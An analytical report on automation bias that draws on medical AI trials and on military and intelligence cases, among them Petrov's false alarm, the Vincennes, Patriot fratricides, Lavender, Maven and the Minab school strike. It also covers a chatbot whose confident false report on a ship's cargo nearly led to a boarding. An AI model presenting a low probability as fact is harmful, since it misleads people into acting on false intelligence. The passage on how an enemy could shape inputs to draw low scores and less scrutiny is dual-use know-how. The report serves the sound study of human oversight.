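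### Wrong ratings and biased models

Radiologists can rely too much on inaccurate AI, even though those in Agarwal's study gave too little weight to a good one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which runs from clearly harmless to very probably malignant. They showed the radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of which they had made wrong on purpose.

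| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did considerably better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right. The drop exaggerates the damage, because the experiment had no condition without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, so nobody knows how these radiologists would have done unaided. A rating can also be one step off on the scale without the radiologist missing a cancer.

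In a later experiment with an outcome closer to a missed cancer, the median reader's hit rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that no cancer was present, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which fits the attention account of omission errors.

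According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch proposed several remedies, including showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its results, and making them feel accountable. None of these looks certain to work. Agarwal's radiologists did see probabilities, and telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect.

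*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the largest medical test of AI explanations, found that they had little effect. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were right 73% of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a model with a built-in bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. By these figures, a hospital's model would reduce accuracy overall if it behaved like the biased one for more than about one patient in five.

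Some clinicians also saw a heat map showing which part of the X-ray had influenced the model. When the model was biased, the map could highlight areas unrelated to the disease, which should have made clinicians suspicious. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement over seeing no explanation was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that such models could be systematically biased.

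### Doctors with language models

Diagnosing a patient from a written history is closer to an analyst's work than reading an X-ray is. Several randomised trials have given doctors such cases with and without a language model, and scored their reasoning or their final diagnosis:

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 US doctors, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
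| Everett and colleagues (2025), 70 US clinicians, customised GPT | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Qazi and colleagues (2026), about 60 doctors in Pakistan, GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues only gave doctors access to a chatbot, and it barely helped. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the model write its own assessment and then point out where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training in using AI beforehand. Both of the later trials found clear gains, so how doctors use a model seems to matter. But the trials differ in too many other ways to compare the size of the gains, and the doctors in Pakistan had the most room to improve.

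In all three, doctors using the model scored lower than the model alone. The models are now old, and a newer one would probably widen that gap unless doctors also got better at using it. However, written cases overstate the model's diagnostic ability, because someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to write down.

Doctors trained to use AI were still misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 trained doctors six cases with a model's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores on them by about 23 points. Every doctor had the model's help, so the trial can't show whether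 the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Trials with real patients are rarer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Kenya. A model checked clinicians' notes in the background and interrupted them only when it found a potentially serious problem, much like the German safety net. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool. How patients said they were doing afterwards did not differ significantly. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study.

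### Working without the aid again

An aid could improve the diagnoses doctors make with it and still leave them worse at diagnosing without it. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the two fields with the strongest evidence of benefit.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

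A drop of 6 points would be serious if the AI had caused it, but the study is a before-and-after comparison, and other things also changed. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have been different. There is some evidence that such changes mattered. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either their skills had declined so far that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had made adenomas harder to find or less common.

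Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may have kept it and merely paid less attention when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI and test both groups without it at intervals. Until then, the Polish result is a reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but not good evidence that aids destroy it.

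### From tumours to threats

The finding most likely to apply outside medicine is that weak alarms about a rare condition are nearly useless to the person who receives them. CAD failed in conditions much like those of a warning centre, with few true cases and many false marks. PRAIM's alerts did better in similar conditions because they were few and appeared only when the machine found strong evidence against a verdict the person had already reached. Agarwal's result should also apply wherever an analyst and a machine read the same reports, because the error of treating two views of one source as independent is not specific to X-rays.

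A military organisation could not easily repeat the trials that established these findings. MASAI's hit rates are based on about 775 cancers, and a warning centre that saw one real attack a year would need more than seven centuries to collect as many cases. Warning centres also get worse feedback. A screening programme eventually learns about most of the dangerous cancers it missed, even if the radiologist responsible never does. If a warning centre raises the alarm and the enemy calls off the attack, the correct warning will look like a false one.

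The rate of breast cancer changes slowly, so PRAIM's designers could set their thresholds on past mammograms and expect them to hold. But during a crisis, the chance of an attack can change within days. A threshold that suits peacetime will then be too high, and the machine's past record will be a poor guide to how many of its alarms are true.

An enemy, unlike a tumour, can also try to look harmless. In MASAI, a mammogram with a low score got one reader instead of two, and in PRAIM radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on one tagged "normal". Giving these cases less attention is sensible when nobody is disguising the dangerous ones. But an enemy who learned which signs produce a low score could design an attack to produce them, so that it received the least scrutiny. The enemy might also jam the system or feed it false data at the worst moment, so unaided skill matters more to an air-defence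 crew than to a colonoscopist whose software rarely fails.

The time available to resolve uncertainty differs between fields. A radiologist who isn't sure can recall the patient, and more tests usually settle the question within a couple of weeks. An intelligence analyst can sometimes ask for another satellite pass. A ship's crew can radio an approaching aircraft, but if nobody answers, they may have to decide within minutes on the evidence they already have.

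## Case reports from warning, air defence, targeting and intelligence

A case report can show that a particular failure is possible, but not how often it happens or what the same people would have concluded without the aid. Suppose that air-defence crews without an aid would shoot down ten airliners over some period, and that an aid prevents nine of these mistakes but causes two new ones. The aid cuts the number of airliners shot down from ten to three, but investigators will report only on those three, and will blame the aid for two of them.

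Accounts of such cases also tend to run together what the machine showed and what people made of it. The two often differed:

| Case | What the machine showed | What people concluded | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet RYAN programme, 1980s | Soviet strength falling relative to American | Disputed | No attack in preparation |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Five missile launches | False alarm | No launches |
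| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | An aircraft climbing, with a civilian code | A fighter descending to attack | An airliner |
| Patriot battery, March 2003 | A missile heading for the battery | The same | A British jet |
| Lavender, Gaza, from 2023 | People's likely links to armed groups | Disputed | Reportedly wrong for about one in ten |
| School in Minab, 2026 | A military site, from an old record | A military target | A school |
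| Chinese ship, 2026 | Parts for a nuclear weapons programme | The same, until a late check | Cargo still unknown |

### Counting the signs of a nuclear attack

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced a joint programme with Soviet military intelligence to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. Its name, RYAN, was an acronym of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers in Western capitals had to report every two weeks on a list of indicators, such as how many windows were lit in government buildings at night, how many cars were parked outside, and whether anybody was stockpiling blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later published many of the orders with the historian Christopher Andrew in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991).

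By late 1984 the KGB's list had grown to 292 indicators, according to a copy in the archive of the East German secret police. If each indicator appears in 5% of ordinary fortnights, about 15 will be present in an average fortnight when nobody is planning anything. An analyst would need to know that peacetime figure to recognise a count of 15 as normal, and the KGB knew little about ordinary life in the places it was watching. For example, it told its London officers to monitor the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid.

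The reports were also less independent than they looked. Gordievsky recalled that officers in London were sceptical of the whole idea but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. For example, if a sign is present in 60% of fortnights before an attack and 10% of quiet ones, its likelihood ratio is 6. If officers report it 80% of the time when they see it and 50% of the time when they don't, the ratio for a report drops to about 1.3. The reports would then mostly reflect Moscow's own fears and contain very little evidence.

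RYAN also included a KGB computer model that combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a score for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above and in danger below 40. By 1984 the score was 45. The model is described in a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence.

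This number was nearly worthless for diagnosing an impending attack. A falling score could justify a somewhat higher base rate for an attack, since Soviet weakness might tempt an enemy to strike. But the score would also fall if the Soviet economy stagnated, whatever the Americans were planning. The lit windows were at least evidence of what officials in London were doing that night.

It is disputed whether RYAN changed what Soviet leaders believed. In November 1983 NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer, and Moscow wrongly told its officers abroad that American bases had gone on alert. US intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not really expected an attack. The advisory board disagreed in 1990 and thought the fear had probably been genuine. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), sides with the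 agencies. Without knowing what the leaders thought, nobody can say whether RYAN made their judgement worse. RYAN does show that an organisation can build an elaborate system of indicators without finding out how often they appear in peacetime.

### Five missiles on a screen

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false, and no missiles arrived. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently set off the sensors.

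Petrov is the usual example of a person who averts disaster by overruling a machine. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but in Petrov's later accounts he telephoned them and told them that the system had malfunctioned.

He gave several reasons. He thought a real first strike would surely involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new and he didn't trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although this was weak evidence at first because missiles would take several minutes to come into view.

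Some invented numbers show how much the first reason could lower the probability of an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, and that the satellites detect 95% of attacks and raise a false alarm on one quiet night in 1,000. An alarm then raises the probability of an attack to about 9%. If only 2% of attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the probability falls to about 0.4%. One patch of sunlit cloud could also produce all five apparent launches, so they were not five separate pieces of evidence.

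This looks like a true "broken leg", a fact that the machine left out and that outweighed its answer. But it helped only because the false alarm showed so few missiles. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The same reasoning would not have exposed that error. Officers dismissed the alarm after checking directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

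The Soviet authorities never published an inquiry into Petrov's alarm, and most of the detail comes from his own recollections, which began about a decade later. He said he had thought the odds of a real attack were roughly even. If so, he reported a false alarm at least as much because he feared the consequences of Soviet retaliation as because he believed no missiles were coming. His case is famous because he was right. An officer who made the same judgement during a real attack would have made a catastrophic error of omission, and no case exists from which to judge how likely that was.

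### The airliner that was climbing

The USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis, one of the most automated air-defence systems of its time, when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that there was no AI to speak of then and that later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel. The Navy's own inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had an unusual advantage, because the ship's computers had recorded what they displayed. Investigators could compare this with what the crew said to one another:

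| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by members of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, about 12,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Higher, and increasing |
| Identification signal | A code of the type civilian aircraft use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew had about seven minutes. They had heard that Iran had moved F-14s to the airport, and they knew what had happened to the *Stark* a year earlier. Early on, an operator reported the military code as coming from the airliner. Fogarty's team found no military code from the airliner in the recordings and thought the operator had probably picked up an aircraft on the ground. Operators had to move a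 marker along with a moving aircraft to read its signal, and this one had apparently left the marker at the airport.

After the crew labelled the aircraft an F-14, they interpreted later readings as consistent with that label. Officers heard that the aircraft was descending, although each recorded altitude was higher than the last. Fogarty attributed this to stress and to the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit a scenario they already expected. The crew also took the aircraft's silence after repeated radio warnings as further evidence against it, but airliner pilots busy with take-off and air traffic control might well not answer a warning addressed to an unidentified aircraft.

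The machine had the right information but presented the crucial fact badly, so the people were not solely at fault. The big screens in the control room did not show height. An operator had to read it as a number on a small display and remember earlier numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. When he endorsed the report, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended work on the displays, which the Navy's TADMUS programme later took up.

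Some later analysts blame the software for more than that. The *Vincennes* and a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had given the airliner different track numbers, and the system merged them by dropping the *Vincennes*'s number. On this account, the system then reassigned the dropped number to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's. This would explain the false descent, but not the military code.

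The captain of the *Sides*, whose ship was not in a gunfight, had also watched the airliner and judged it not to be a threat. His judgement suggests that the available information was good enough for a correct diagnosis, and that the failure lay in how the *Vincennes*'s crew received and used it. The recordings showed no descent, so the crew gave too little weight to good data from a machine and too much to one another's spoken reports. The case is therefore poor evidence for automation bias.

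### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Fifteen years later, the crew did believe its computer. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery, which can shoot down aircraft and missiles, tracked a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The Patriot crew had about a minute to respond, and they fired, killing both airmen.

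The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes:

- The software's rules for recognising such missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed.
- The battery was working on its own, because its communications equipment had not yet arrived. It had no link to a headquarters with a wider picture of the air traffic.
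- The crew's training had concentrated on threats in general and had taught them little about recognising false alarms.

The crew made a commission error, but it is unclear whether this was automation bias. A missile of that type would have hit them within moments, nothing else in front of them contradicted the screen, and they had no way of asking anyone, so it is hard to say what they should have noticed. Only the people who had set up the software and planned the deployment had time to notice that almost everything in that sky was friendly.

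The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms, nearly as many as there were real missiles. This is only a rough guide, because many sorties went nowhere near a battery and others passed several. The board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That had seemed sensible for a war with heavy missile attacks and few friendly aircraft overhead, but this war had few missile attacks and many friendly aircraft.

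On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile where there was none. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery's crew were ordered to bring their launchers to a ready state. When they did, the battery, which was in automatic mode, fired without an order from anyone on the crew. People nominally supervised the engagement, but their last real judgement was whether to ready the launchers.

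Patriot also engaged missiles nine times, and the Defense Science Board judged its performance against them a substantial success. A crew that distrusted every missile warning would not have shot down the Tornado or the F/A-18, but it might have let a real missile reach a camp full of soldiers.

### An all-clear in Kuwait

A machine that raises no alarm can also mislead people. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. About 20 minutes later an Iranian drone came through the roof of the command post and killed six of them.

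The Army's inquiry found that radar had not detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded, according to *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Straits Times. It is not established whether the all-clear was based on the radar, so this may or may not be an omission error as the experiments define it. The circumstances did call for caution about the lack of an alarm. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, soldiers had seen intelligence that the site was on an Iranian target list, and the Army's investigators called the attacks the most intense air attacks on US forces since the Second World War.

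Suppose the chance of a drone strike in the next hour was 10%, and radar would miss three drones in ten. A clear screen would lower the chance to about 3%. That is still much higher than on an ordinary morning, even though the screen would look the same.

### Scores for people in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported on an Israeli system called Lavender. The officers said the software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. Keating summarises the outlet's two main charges as being that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system and that it made errors as much as 10% of the time.

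The officers said that early in the war the army checked a sample of several hundred of the system's targets by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and approved wider use. After that, they said, some officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. The errors they described included people with the same name or nickname as a militant, and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

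The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying in a statement that the *Guardian* published at the time that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. The army said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the conditions in international law and in the army's own directives.

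These accounts disagree about what the machine did and what people did afterwards. In this report's terms, the army describes a tabulating aid whose users make the diagnosis, and the officers describe an aggregating aid whose users mostly accept its answer. Both could be partly true if the written rules required an independent examination and some units skipped it. No public inquiry has examined the system's records, and outsiders can't check either account.

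If the officers' account is right, the 20-second check was nearly useless for diagnosing whether a target was a militant. If 90% of the people marked are militants, nearly all militants are men, and four in five of those wrongly marked are men, learning that a target is a man raises the probability that he is a militant from 90% to about 92%. The check would stop strikes on some women wrongly marked, but it can't distinguish a militant from another man with the same nickname. If 37,000 people were marked, a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 were marked wrongly.

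An officer who was 90% confident in each answer would have been well calibrated and would have shown no automation bias in diagnosis. Whether a 90% chance is enough to kill someone at home with his family is a question about the stakes. The 10% error figure is weak because it comes from unnamed sources, and because "correct" in the sample presumably meant that the name agreed with other intelligence, which could be wrong in the same way. It also does not measure how many militants the system missed.

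### Maven and a vehicle in Syria

The closest American counterpart is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone footage. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, now merges feeds from many sources on one screen for planning and command.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, recounts an early case from the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

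If the survivor's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people wrongly inferred that it was hostile, perhaps because it had appeared on a screen devoted to threats. They would not have made this error without the detection, so here a more sensitive machine led to a wrong diagnosis by giving people one more ambiguous case to judge in very little time.

Shabibi also examined early use of Maven in Somalia, where civilian harm increased, and found no evidence that Maven reduced it. The government keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so other causes of the increase can't be ruled out.

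### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. The fullest account of the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

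The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed new walls and entrances between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, people reviewed the site again in later years but did not correct that database.

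So the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven in 2026, and Maven included it in the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why they expected this, and Palantir says it is not responsible for identifying such deficiencies.

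Press reports often treat this as one failure, but it contains several possible faults, with very different amounts of evidence:

| Possible fault | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Strong: the old classification was still in the database | Why later reviewers left it there |
| An error by the software | None reported, and Palantir denies any | Whether Maven nominated the school or raised its priority |
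| Too much reliance on the software | Unnamed officials say that some staff expected warnings | Whether those staff would otherwise have checked |
| Too little human review | Civilian-harm specialists never looked at the site | Whether they would have noticed the school |

Central Command's team of those specialists had been cut from ten people to one, and planners did not involve the team anyway.

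*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argued in March that people had made the decisive mistakes. Its sources, former officials and people familiar with the campaign, thought the compound had probably been on a target list for years. Reviewers would have looked at it again a day or two before the strike, but without older images for comparison they had little reason to doubt the record. A simple internet search could have turned up the school. On this view, the fault was too little automated checking. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that people give too much weight to the output of automated systems. But it also reports a former defence official's warning against assuming that Maven nominated the school.

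These views are compatible. The wrong diagnosis predated Maven, so Albergotti is right about its origin, but Maven may still have made the error harder to catch. An entry among more than 150 merged data feeds can look as if many sources support it, when its classification comes from a single old record. Staff who believe that the software checks for inconsistencies also have less reason to look for them, which can lead to a classic omission error even if the software works as intended.

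Speed can also increase the number of mistaken strikes in a given period without raising the error rate. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If one record in 1,000 wrongly marks a civilian site as military, a campaign of that size will strike about one such site on the first day and a dozen more within the month. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian harm has often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

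It is therefore unclear what would have happened without Maven. Planners with the same database and a slower process might still have hit the school, or they might have struck fewer sites on the first day and checked this one again.

### What has changed since, and what is still secret

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report on dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made to the system. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more open-source information, and planned targets go through a stricter review before a strike. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself. It also can't correct the military's authoritative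 databases, so a record like the one that led to the strike can remain there even after the software flags it.

A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many they caught, how many they missed or how many flags were false.

The changes could also make a missing flag more persuasive, because they give reviewers a good reason to expect a warning from Maven. Before February, reviewers who expected one had no such reason. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are out of date, human reviewers alone would catch 6, and the software catches 8. If people and software make independent errors, both will miss about one bad record. If reviewers stop looking at anything the software hasn't flagged, two will be missed. That is still better than the four that people alone would miss, but it loses roughly a third of the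 improvement the software could have made.

The Pentagon has not released its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report of a delay in July. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, sources told Bloomberg in October that officials meant to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The report was still secret in late November, when O'Connor wrote.

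Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission also said that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. This legal finding concerns the checks that people failed to make, and it doesn't settle whether the software made those checks less likely.

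### The Chinese ship

In Minab the error was in the data before anyone used a machine, but in another incident of the same war a machine apparently produced the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed that incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

In spring 2026 an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepts from government databases and identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to Ynetnews, citing CNN, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined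 the report more closely and found the mistake.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The type of chatbot may not matter much. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* quotes a former official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

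How the chatbot went wrong is also unknown, but an invented example shows one possible way. Many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 carries parts for a weapons programme, and that half of those ships list a certain type of valve, as do 2% of the other ships. Finding the valve listed raises the probability that a ship is carrying weapons parts from 0.1% to about 2.4%, which is a good reason to look further. A chatbot that answers "these are components for a nuclear weapons programme" presents that 2.4% chance as a fact, and the reader cannot recover the probability from the answer.

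The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. The standard format hid the fact that the answer came from a chatbot and made it look like the work of a trained analyst who had weighed the sources. Officers are used to acting on such documents. Those who believed this one did not know they were trusting a machine, so training them to be wary of automation would not have helped unless someone had told them it was involved. The mixture of sources made checking even harder, because a reader who saw that the report drew on secret intercepts could easily assume that the intercepts confirmed the diagnosis.

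Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That seems likely, but it isn't clear from the reports whether the analyst had grounds for doubt, such as a manifest that plainly listed something else. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the sources. An unaided analyst might have made the same mistake more slowly, or might have read the manifest and avoided it.

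Who found the error matters for judging whether human review works. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information. Keating says it is unclear from CNN's report how anyone discovered the error. If experienced analysts did catch it from the original sources, the evidence for the right diagnosis was available all along, as it was on the *Vincennes*, but there had been no occasion to read it.

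This case involved an imminent boarding. One of CNN's sources said AI tools had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence community. Few of those would have arisen with aircraft already in the air waiting for an answer, and a false report that only fed into a background briefing would have been much more likely to go unnoticed.

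## What the findings imply for command and intelligence fusion

A fusion analyst may have a satellite photograph, an intercepted phone call, an informer's story and a newspaper article, all about the same airfield. Some of this evidence may be deceptive, two of the reports may come from one source and be counted twice, and the person who makes the diagnosis may not be the one who saw the aid's output. Most of the laboratory tasks had none of these problems, so an aid that works in the laboratory may fail in ways the experiments could not reveal.

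### One source counted twice

Suppose the chance that a neighbour is preparing an attack is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An informer says that troops have drawn live ammunition, and such a report is six times as likely before an attack as in peacetime. The odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. An allied service then reports the same claim, which it got from the same informer. The second report adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 40%. If an aid treats the report as independent and multiplies by six again, the odds become 36 to 9, or 80%.

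Often nobody knows whether two reports share a source. Suppose an informer would make such a report before 60% of attacks and in 10% of quiet periods, and there is an even chance that the allied report is a copy of the first. A copy appears whether or not an attack is coming, so once the first report is in, the second will follow in 80% of cases before an attack and in 55% of cases in quiet periods. The second report's likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5, which raises the probability of an attack from 40% to 49%. An analyst who split the difference between 40%, the probability if the second report is a copy, and 80%, the probability if it is independent, would estimate 60%, which is much too high.

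This error has had serious consequences. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the American belief that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one informer, code-named Curveball, whose claims had gone out in almost 100 reports. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified one of the few supporting sources as a fabricator, but it had not recalled his reports, and analysts went on using them.

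Ignoring the links between items can also hide a correct answer. Blunt, Luckie and colleagues (1967) give an example with flags in *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research. Enemy ships fly a black triangle half the time and a white square the other half, while friendly ships fly a black square or a white triangle. Neither colour nor shape alone shows whose ship it is, so a machine that scores them separately will leave the probability that a ship flying a white triangle is friendly at 50%, even though only friendly ships fly that flag.

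Blunt and colleagues thought that treating connected evidence as independent might still be good enough for most practical purposes, since tracing every connection could take a lot of time for little gain. That is reasonable when many sources each contribute a little, but it is a poor assumption when most of the file comes from one informer.

Language models could make double counting more common. A model might describe a claim as widely reported after finding five documents that all go back to one intercept. If an analyst files the model's summary, the next search may return it as a sixth document. Computers could also help catch double counting, because they can easily compare thousands of reports for shared wording, dates and source numbers, a tedious task for people. An aid that did only this would remove one of the worst errors in the evidence and leave the diagnosis to the analyst.

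### When the enemy supplies the evidence

In another of their examples, an analyst has to work out what an enemy is building at a site. The starting probabilities are 44% each for submarine pens and an airfield, and 6% each for a radar site and a missile site. Then a professor with long experience of submarine pens visits twice, a naval supply company arrives, and money comes from a finance office that has paid for every known submarine pen. Applying Bayes's theorem to the analyst's own estimates of how likely each sign is for each kind of site raises the probability of submarine pens to 80% and lowers that of a missile site to 1.5%.

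An enemy could easily stage all three signs. If it did so whenever it built a missile site, the signs would always be present at one, and the correct probability of a missile site given the signs would be 12.5%, double the starting figure. The calculation is wrong by a factor of eight because its likelihoods are for an enemy that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

An enemy can also mislead an aid without faking anything. Before the war of October 1973, Egypt repeatedly held exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise. If troop movements occur in 50% of months before an attack and 5% of quiet months, their likelihood ratio is 10. An enemy that wants to make them less informative can hold exercises that raise the second figure to 40%, which cuts the ratio to 1.25. An aid that learns its weights from recent records will then correctly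 treat troop movements as weak evidence.

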